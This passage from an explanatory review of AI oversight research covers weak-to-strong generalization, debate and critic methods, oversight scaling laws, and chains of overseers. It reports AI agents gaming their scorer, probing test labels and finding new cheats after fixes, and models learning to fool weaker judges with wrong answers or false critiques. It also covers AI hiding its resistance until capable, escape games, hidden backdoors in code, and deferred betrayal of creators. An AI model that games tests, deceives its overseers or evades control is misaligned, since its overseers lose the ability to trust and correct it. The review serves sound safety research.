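| 4 | 35% | Complies | Complies |
| 5 | 60% | Resists | Complies |

For four rounds the two AIs behave identically, so an overseer who measures only behaviour can't tell which one it has and finds no error to correct in either. Overseers can still restrain the AI without changing its goals. They can raise the threshold by making failure worse for the AI, or lower p by limiting what it can reach.

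In the same table, the AI's ability rises steadily, but its behaviour changes all at once between rounds four and five. The reader of Millidge's post who raised capability thresholds warned that earlier trends could be highly misleading when changes come in jumps. The same reader suggested that self-improvement might strengthen an AI's tendency to pursue goals in general, including wrong ones, since a system that pursues goals benefits from getting better at pursuing them. Millidge expects agents that learn continually while they work, which would leave no natural gap between rounds in which to test them.

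The calculation assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately. The July agents badly misjudged their scorer, and a misaligned AI might also overestimate its chances and resist too early. If one run in 100,000 made this mistake, a company with a million runs a day would see about ten failed attempts daily, well before round five. Those attempts would give a controller an error to respond to, but only if the mistakes were spread out and someone recognised what they meant. Copies of one model might share the same judgement and all wait. And if developers retrained the model only until the attempts stopped, it might learn to judge its chances better without changing its goals.

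The July incident gives Millidge some support. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. This is the kind of gradual drift his loop is meant to correct, and a suitable monitor could have tracked it. But OpenAI refined its monitors to look for this behaviour only after the attack, and the drift happened within a training run, between the points at which Millidge's loop would test.

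The reader who set out the pessimists' case does not agree with it. He estimated a roughly 67% chance that future AI will keep doing what it says it will do and caring about what it says it cares about, though he called this a naive opinion. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that Millidge's controller would be working without the AI's help.

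## Train the stronger model on the weaker model's judgments

A weak overseer that trains a stronger model will sometimes reward the wrong answer. The stronger model may learn those mistakes, but it may also infer what the overseer intended and outperform it, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers at OpenAI published the first large set of measurements of this effect in December 2023.

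### A small model teaches a large one

Nobody has a superhuman AI to practise on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human overseer and a large one for the superhuman AI. For the language tasks, they worked in this order:

1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with the true labels.
2. The teacher labelled the other half, and its mistakes stayed in.
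3. They trained the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do. They called its score the strong ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how accurate the student is. With the same teacher and a ceiling of 62%, a student at 61% would also score 0.5.

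All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The language tasks came from 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The models also had to name the best move in chess puzzles and, for reward modelling, predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer.

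| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Recovered more | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% at small gaps, near zero with the weakest teachers | Recovered less | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra training on the text of the answers |

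These figures are dated, since GPT-4 is far behind the leading models of 2026, but the pattern is still informative. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but they improved on them least in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train models on human preferences. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that RLHF would scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. In chess, some students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model did before any training on puzzles.

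### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss is a change to the training target. Instead of pushing the student towards the teacher's answer, it pushes the student towards a mixture of the teacher's answer and its own:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's verdict

The student's verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the largest students, α rose from zero to 0.75 early in training, so they learned mainly from the teacher's labels before their own verdicts carried much weight. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, and the student leans towards yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, which favours the student's answer over the teacher's.

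This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. When the gap between teacher and student was small, it did slightly worse than plain training. Because half the right answers in each dataset were yes, the method also set the threshold for a yes so that half of each batch passed, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

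For chess, Burns and colleagues inserted two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, and each model taught the next larger one. This helped because chess students recovered most when the gap between student and teacher was small. The same approach brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, where a narrower gap had not made the plain method work much better.

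Extra training on the text of ChatGPT's answers, without any preferences, raised the PGR in reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. None of the three methods worked on every task, and reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF, remained the hardest.

### Why a poor teacher can be enough

Someone who barely knows birds might sort photographs into robins and other birds and get a fifth of them wrong. An ornithologist given the two piles without explanation would soon guess what they were for, and could sort the next batch better than the beginner. The ornithologist could already recognise robins, and needed the piles only to work out which part of their knowledge to use.

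Burns and colleagues think something similar happens in a large model. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Training on the weak labels then only has to get the model to use that representation.

One of their tests supports this explanation, because training a large model on the teacher's flawed labels made the true answers easier to find inside it. They used true labels to fit a simple linear formula that predicted the answers from the model's internal numbers. The formula got 72% of the questions right before the training and 78% when they refitted it afterward. Full training on true labels reached 82%.

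Another test addresses the suspicion that the students had already read the answers on the internet. AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled 56.6% of images correctly, taught a model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered about two-fifths of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling.

### The gain is the disagreement

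Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that sounds odd at first: the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to match the teacher's labels. With errors measured as average squared differences,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

A taxi company shows why. The true fare is €2 per kilometre, so trips of 1, 2 and 3 km cost €2, €4 and €6. The teacher labels them €3, €3 and €7, which makes its average squared error 1. The student already knows that fares are proportional to distance and only has to find the price per kilometre. No single price fits all three labels. The closest is €2.14, which gives these fares:

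| Trip | True fare | Teacher's label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | €2 | €3 | €2.14 |
| 2 km | €4 | €3 | €4.29 |
| 3 km | €6 | €7 | €6.43 |

The student differs from the teacher by 0.90 on average and from the truth by only 0.10. These add up to the teacher's error of 1. The student couldn't fit most of the teacher's mistakes, so it didn't learn them.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Everything the student could learn forms a region, with the truth at a point inside it and the teacher's labels at a point outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the labels. If the region has no dents, the lines from the student to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

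The result assumes that training finds the best fit, that the region is convex (has no dents), and that the truth lies inside it. A more general version allows the truth to lie slightly outside the region and the number of labels to be limited, but with some extra error. In simulations that roughly met the conditions, the gain was almost exactly equal to the disagreement.

If the student can't represent the truth, its disagreement with the teacher is no longer a sign of improvement. Suppose the real fare is €3 plus €1 per kilometre, and the teacher labels every trip perfectly. A student that can only represent fares as a price per kilometre disagrees with the teacher by 1.29, and all of that disagreement is error. Charikar and colleagues saw the same effect when they had the strong model teach the weak one. They also found that a larger network isn't always the stronger student. With little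 data for its initial training, a deep network formed a worse representation than a shallow one, and its disagreements with the shallow teacher made it less accurate.

An overseer therefore can't tell from a student's disagreement alone whether the student knows better. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among several teacher-student pairs by taking the one with the smallest value of the teacher's error minus the disagreement. In a test on molecular properties with eight teachers, this picked the best student. But calculating the teacher's error requires some true labels, which nobody will have for tasks that only a superhuman model can do.

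The original theorem covers predictions of numbers, such as fares. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to choosing between categories and measures disagreement with KL divergence.

### Mistakes with good neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the improvement by similarities between examples. The teacher can be as crude as two rules that label a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leave all other reviews unlabeled.

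The rules will wrongly mark "the plot is an incredible mess" as positive and correctly mark "the plot is a horrible mess" as negative. A student that understands that the two sentences mean nearly the same thing will tend to give them the same answer, so if it copies the mistake on one, it will tend to get the other wrong. If a mislabelled review has four correctly labelled neighbours like this, copying the teacher's mistake matches one label and misses four, so the student fits the labels best by giving all five the correct answer.

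The same resemblance lets it judge reviews that contain neither word, because they are similar to reviews that contain one of them. A student that only counts words gets none of these benefits. It can reproduce the teacher's judgments perfectly by learning just the two rules.

The argument needs a teacher that is right more than half the time on each kind of review, and a student that usually treats similar reviews alike. It also needs mislabelled reviews to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues show how to check this last condition on real data. Sarcastic reviews might fail the check. If the rules get nearly all of them wrong, the neighbours of a mislabelled sarcastic review are mostly other mislabelled sarcastic reviews, so training doesn't correct the student's mistakes. An overseer that can't recognise a whole class of security flaws would cause the same problem.

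### When the student learns the mistakes

Both theories imply that an overseer's consistent errors do more damage than its random ones. If the taxi teacher overcharges by 50% on every trip, its labels are €3, €6 and €9. The student fits them exactly with €3 per kilometre, so its disagreement with the teacher and its gain over the teacher are both zero.

Burns and colleagues tested this by giving students labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students did far better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on the teacher when they could reproduce its reasoning exactly. In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

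That test matters because a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what a human judge will say. The GPT-4 models were poor at predicting the judgments of the small models that taught them, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. These results are encouraging for models teaching other models, but they may not apply when people teach models that have read most of what people write.

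Training for too long makes the copying worse. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, much like the true scores in Gao and colleagues' reward model experiments. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 more points of the performance gap in reward modelling and 15 in the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It also finds that the teacher must generalize well and be calibrated, meaning that answers to which it assigns an 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time.

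### When the labels have nothing to point to

In a separate chess test, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse. An overseer that can judge only simple cases may run into this limit even if it never makes a mistake.

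*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier, P(IK), to estimate in advance whether the strong student knows the answer to a question. A classifier trained only on one set of science questions also worked to a degree on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. If such estimates also work on harder material, a developer could rely on the student where it probably knows the answer and look for other help where it doesn't.

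### When the teacher cannot tell

Pessimists worry most that the student will behave differently where its teacher can't see. Suppose a strong model can write a program honestly or with a hidden back door, and the weak teacher gives both versions the same mark. The marks then don't favor the honest version, so which one the student writes depends on the tendencies it had before training. A high PGR on questions with known answers would not reveal those tendencies.

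Burns and colleagues set this case aside. In their plan for using the method, they assume that a model fresh from its initial training is very capable but has no long-term goals of its own, and so isn't deceiving anyone. The weak labels are meant to bring out the abilities of this safe model, which people could then use to build a safe agent.

Without that assumption, the confidence loss looks less attractive. Suppose the teacher correctly gives a piece of code only a 10% chance of being safe, while the student judges it safe. With α at 0.75, the training target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.78, and the teacher's correct objection is lost. The method helps because it lets a knowledgeable student overrule a mistaken teacher, but it can't distinguish that case from a dishonest student overruling a correct teacher.

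### AI agents look for better methods

Most of the original experiments required a single label or move. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to interactive tasks, where a model has to take a series of actions. The strong model learned from records of a weaker model's attempts, including the failed ones. It consistently outperformed the weaker model and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert demonstrations. The extension is useful because AI agents work in long series of actions, but this result leaves most of the problem unsolved.

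In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research this problem themselves, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst.

| | Human researchers | Nine Claude agents |
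|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days (800 agent-hours in total) |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

Anthropic put the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Several of the ideas worked well on their own. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model groups similar examples. This is close to what one would do based on the theory of good neighbours. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated where the teacher was likely to be wrong and combined the teacher's labels with the strong model's predictions.

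The 0.97 figure probably makes the progress look larger than it is. The agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They also cheated. An agent could find the true label of a test question by changing a single answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

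Tests on new material were less encouraging. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and code. A second idea worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse there. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they drew out the model's initial opinions badly, and they had tried only one simple method.

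Neither outcome is surprising if weak labels work by pointing the student to what it already believes, because such a method will fail wherever those beliefs are weak or hard to read. The agents could find good methods quickly because the researchers had the true labels and could score every attempt. People couldn't score the tasks that motivate the research, so a method developed on tasks they can score has to carry over to those. The trial on Sonnet 4 was an easier version of that step, and it didn't succeed.

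In a follow-up, Anthropic extended the approach from accuracy to conduct. It had Claude train models without supervision to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Is this control?

Training on weak labels resembles feedback control, since each step compares the student's output with a label and reduces the difference. But while a good thermostat reaches its set-point and brings the error to zero, a student that brought its error against the teacher's labels to zero would copy every mistake, and its PGR would be 0. Weak-to-strong generalization happens only when the trained student still disagrees with some of the labels, and the result is good only if the student's own tendencies lead it to good answers.

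Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, describe the difference as one between "teaching" and "guarding", or roughly between training an AI and restraining it. A weak teacher with a strong student seems to break Ashby's law of requisite variety, but they argue that the law applies only to the guard. Their wider theory treats a guard's collapse as a sudden tipping point, and they acknowledge that nobody has verified any of its claims on a real system. The distinction between teaching and guarding doesn't depend on that theory, though, and there are good reasons to keep it.

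Random mistakes matter less in a teacher than in a guard. A teacher that mislabels a random fifth of its examples can still produce an excellent student, because the mistakes have no pattern for the student to learn. But a guard that misses a fifth of harmful actions lets that fifth happen. Li and Lu cite two trials in which reviewers each caught between 21% and 30% of the faults in a single pass. At those rates, it takes between 8 and 13 reviewers to miss fewer than 5% of the faults, and only if they don't tend to miss the same ones.

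Teaching also depends on what the student knows and is inclined to do, and it ends when training ends, so the teacher isn't there if the student later meets a situation the labels didn't cover. A guard has to be there, but it doesn't depend on the good intentions of the system it guards. It must be out of that system's reach, and Li and Lu make this independence their central requirement. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its makers had relied on its software for safety checks that separate hardware had carried out in earlier models. By this standard, most alignment training is teaching, because it makes a model more likely to obey a guard but doesn't provide one.

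Li and Lu overstate what a guard needs when they say that it must distinguish as many kinds of behaviour as the system can show, because an off switch works the same way against any plan. But the guard may well need training of its own to recognise when to use the switch.

That is also how Burns and colleagues hoped to use their method. A weak overseer would train a strong model to recognise unsafe code or dishonest answers, and developers could then use that model to judge others. If this worked, the training would supply the sensor that Millidge's loop lacks. But the thermostat was easy to trust because it was a simple, weak device, and a classifier built from a strong model is not. If the classifier was built from the same base model as the system it watches, the two may share blind spots, like the judges that Goel and colleagues studied. And if developers then train the watched system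 to score well with the classifier, the classifier becomes another proxy that the system can exploit. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but left that kind of training for later work.

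## Give the weaker overseer help, or build a chain of overseers

Weak-to-strong training leaves the overseer's judgments unchanged and relies on the student to overcome their errors. Developers can instead try to improve the judgments, using methods called scalable oversight. Most of these methods give the overseer an AI assistant, which may itself be wrong or dishonest.

### A non-expert with an unreliable assistant

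To find out whether such help works, researchers need tasks that the overseer can't judge alone but somebody else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test that uses a model that is better at some task than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people work with the model and try to match the experts. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to measure how close the others came. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. For example, people with no medical training might use a chatbot to help diagnose patients, and doctors would then grade the diagnoses.

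In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. People who chatted with an unreliable language model before answering did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than people without the model. They must therefore have caught some of its mistakes instead of just copying its answers. However, nothing in the experiment rewarded the model for misleading them.

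### Two models argue and a weaker judge decides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to use AI advisers that might mislead. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or an AI, picks the winner. For example, one model might claim that a company's 400-page accounts show a profit, and the other might reply that they show a loss because an invoice on page 212 appears twice. To check this, the judge only has to read page 212. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

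That condition may not hold. A dishonest debater could hide its mistake in an argument so long that even an honest opponent can't point to the faulty step. Theorists have designed versions of debate to reduce this problem. Two advanced debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Debate did better on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat, because half the consultants had to argue for a wrong answer and there was no opponent to challenge them.

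A fairer comparison is with a judge that answers alone, and debate did better than that when the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge. It helped little or not at all on mathematics, logic and science questions, where everyone had the same information. In 2024, debate was therefore better at passing facts to a weak judge than at making up for weak reasoning.

Debate looked more useful when the models could choose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

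### When a critic helps

Newer models have produced larger gains. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a problem and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge read both sides and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the solver argued for its own answer without a critic.

The researchers did not score the judges by accuracy, because a judge that approves everything can look accurate. If 70% of the solutions are right, it is right 70% of the time. They used macro-F1, which starts with a separate score for each verdict:

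F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that approves everything scores 82% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

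| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
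| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

Two of the judges that gained most could solve few of the problems themselves. This means a weak overseer can use a critic's help to judge work it could not have done.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

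Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is especially useful in training. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing, so one critique per answer may be enough when the judge only has to give a verdict.

### Human judges gain more than AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people across five experiments. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

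| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people with a weighted vote, debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but one person who had read a debate was still a poor judge, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Results across the weaker AI judges were mixed.

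Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve their accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In groups of different models, those in the minority changed their answers more often when they were wrong. This is another reason to avoid overseers that share blind spots.

### Training against a critic

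A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may still fail once a model is trained to score well with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training was from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class and played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

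Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, as in the experiments on reward models. With a critic, the judge distinguished right from wrong solutions for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
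| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed high, because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed that, but it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to win with false objections. A critic is a second system that may learn to fool the judge, so developers have to make sure neither system has an unfair advantage.

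### How the odds fall as the gap grows

Those experiments each used a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change with the capability gap. They had language models play four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting.
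- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the true answer after two debaters have argued.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer tries to spot a hidden flaw that the opponent has put into a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model.

Engels and colleagues rated each model on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The difference between two ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

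chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. In each game, every model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, served as the measure of its general ability.

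They expected skill in a game to depend on general ability g in three stages:

| General ability | Skill in the game |
|---|---|
| Below g₁ | Constant, at a low level |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | Low level + α × (g − g₁) |
| Above g₂ | Constant, at a high level |

A toddler loses every chess game, and a slightly cleverer toddler would too. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so more intelligence can't help either of them. Between these extremes, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. For the four oversight games, a statistical test was used to choose between the full curve and simpler ones, such as a straight line.

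| Game | What more general ability did | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improved both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improved the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improved both sides, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improved the monitor but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time, so all four results are poor. They are also extrapolations, because the 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The opponents had been told to role-play, and their behavior may not resemble a real attempt to escape.

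The detailed results for Backdoor Code are less discouraging than its slope. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their flawed programs worked, but they were no better at getting a working program past the reviewer. It is unclear whether much stronger models would also learn to hide the flaw better.

### Each generation oversees the next

The success rates in the table already assume a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. For each game, the researchers chose the number of links that gave the highest success rate.

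The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described iterated amplification. Suppose a person wants to know whether a 300-page contract is fair. They divide the question into smaller ones, give each to a copy of the current AI, and combine the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly. With copies of the new AI, the person can take on a harder question, and the process repeats. The person never has to judge a large jump in ability, but the method works only if hard questions divide into easier ones and each round of training preserves what the person intended.

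In the same year, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as using increasingly capable reward models to help train increasingly powerful AI systems. In 2023 OpenAI went further, planning an AI that would do alignment research at roughly human level and help oversee more capable systems.

Engels and colleagues calculated when a chain improves the odds. All the links must hold, so they multiplied the chances of success at each one. Suppose the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. The results depend on who would have the advantage if both players were equally able:

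| Links in the chain | Success if the game favours the overseer by 400 points | Success if the game favours neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Four small steps are much safer than one large step if the overseer has an advantage, but otherwise each extra link only adds another chance to fail. Developers therefore have to find forms of oversight that favour the overseer before a chain can help. Even then, a success rate of 33% would be far too low for a system that could do serious harm.

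The danger also accumulates if developers repeat the whole process. If they ran it every month with a 10% chance of permanently losing control each time, their chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven months.

### How errors build up along a chain

In that calculation, each link either holds or breaks. A model might instead pass on slightly wrong values, which its successor makes worse. Suppose that in every round the overseer corrects a share c of the error, the remaining error grows by a factor of 1.3, and training adds one new unit:

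next error = 1.3 × (1 − c) × error + 1

The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how an AI's values change over such rounds. Starting from no error, they give:

| Rounds | No correction | 20% corrected | 40% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 42.6 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 630 | 29.8 | 4.5 |

With 40% correction, the error settles near 4.5. With 20%, it keeps growing, because 1.3 × 0.8 is 1.04, which is more than 1. An overseer that corrects more than about 23% of the error can keep it within a limit but never removes all of it, much as proportional control left the living room slightly cold.

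This supports Millidge's view that a controller need not be perfect, but it also shows that control depends heavily on the sensor. If an overseer can see only half of the error and corrects 40% of what it sees, it corrects 20% of the total. The error then keeps growing, whereas correcting 40% of the total would have let it settle.

The result is worse if the overseer misses the same kind of error every time. Suppose that kind makes up half of each new unit. After ten rounds the hidden error has grown to 21.3, while the visible error is about 2.1 and close to its limit. Judging by its own measurements, the overseer would think everything was under control.

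The share corrected could also shrink as the models become more capable. If it starts at 40% and falls by three percentage points each round, it drops below the dividing line in round seven. A chain can therefore work for six rounds and then fail, even if nobody changes the method.

### Controlling the next AI or creating it

In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a critic compared the plan to "IQ 60 people controlling IQ 80 people", who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on until the first group runs a government. Such a chain would almost certainly break, because each group could give false reports to the less intelligent group overseeing it, and the first group would have no way to tell.

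The post's author accepted the picture but replaced "controlling" with "creating". Suppose developers trust an AI that can do three months of research by itself. That AI keeps a successor that can do six months of research under restraint while the successor works on shorter tasks. If all goes well, it trusts the successor to create an AI that can do twelve months of research. The author conceded that the people at the start could not control the AIs at the end, which would be quite capable of doing something else, but thought people could still trust them because a trustworthy AI had created each one.

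The change answers part of the objection, because an AI that trains its successor can choose the training data and inspect the result, whereas people with an IQ of 60 have no say in what people with an IQ of 80 want. But the change also gives up control in the engineering sense. The people at the start of the chain would depend on a series of past decisions to trust each successor, rather than continually measuring and correcting as a thermostat does.

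One wrong decision could spoil all the later ones. An AI might do its six-month tasks well and plan to betray its creators only when it builds a successor. The post's author thinks overseers might detect such a plan, and suggests a varied population of AI researchers that look for faults in each other, but doesn't know whether this would work. The critic also argues that the plan fails at the first step if it is hard to get trustworthy work from an AI. This seems right, because people have to establish trust in the first AI by some other means before a chain can pass it along.

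Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing some tasks over to AIs fully while people keep control of the others, and expects this to matter well before full deference. Developers could start by handing over work that people can still check.

### AI agents that correct other models

One example of this kind of work is repairing faults that a benchmark can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

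Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. It could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so closing 40% of the gap on each of two benchmarks counted as 40%, but closing 80% on one and nothing on the other counted as zero.

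For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass it. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 attempts. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

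In one trial that came close to being a link in such a chain, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

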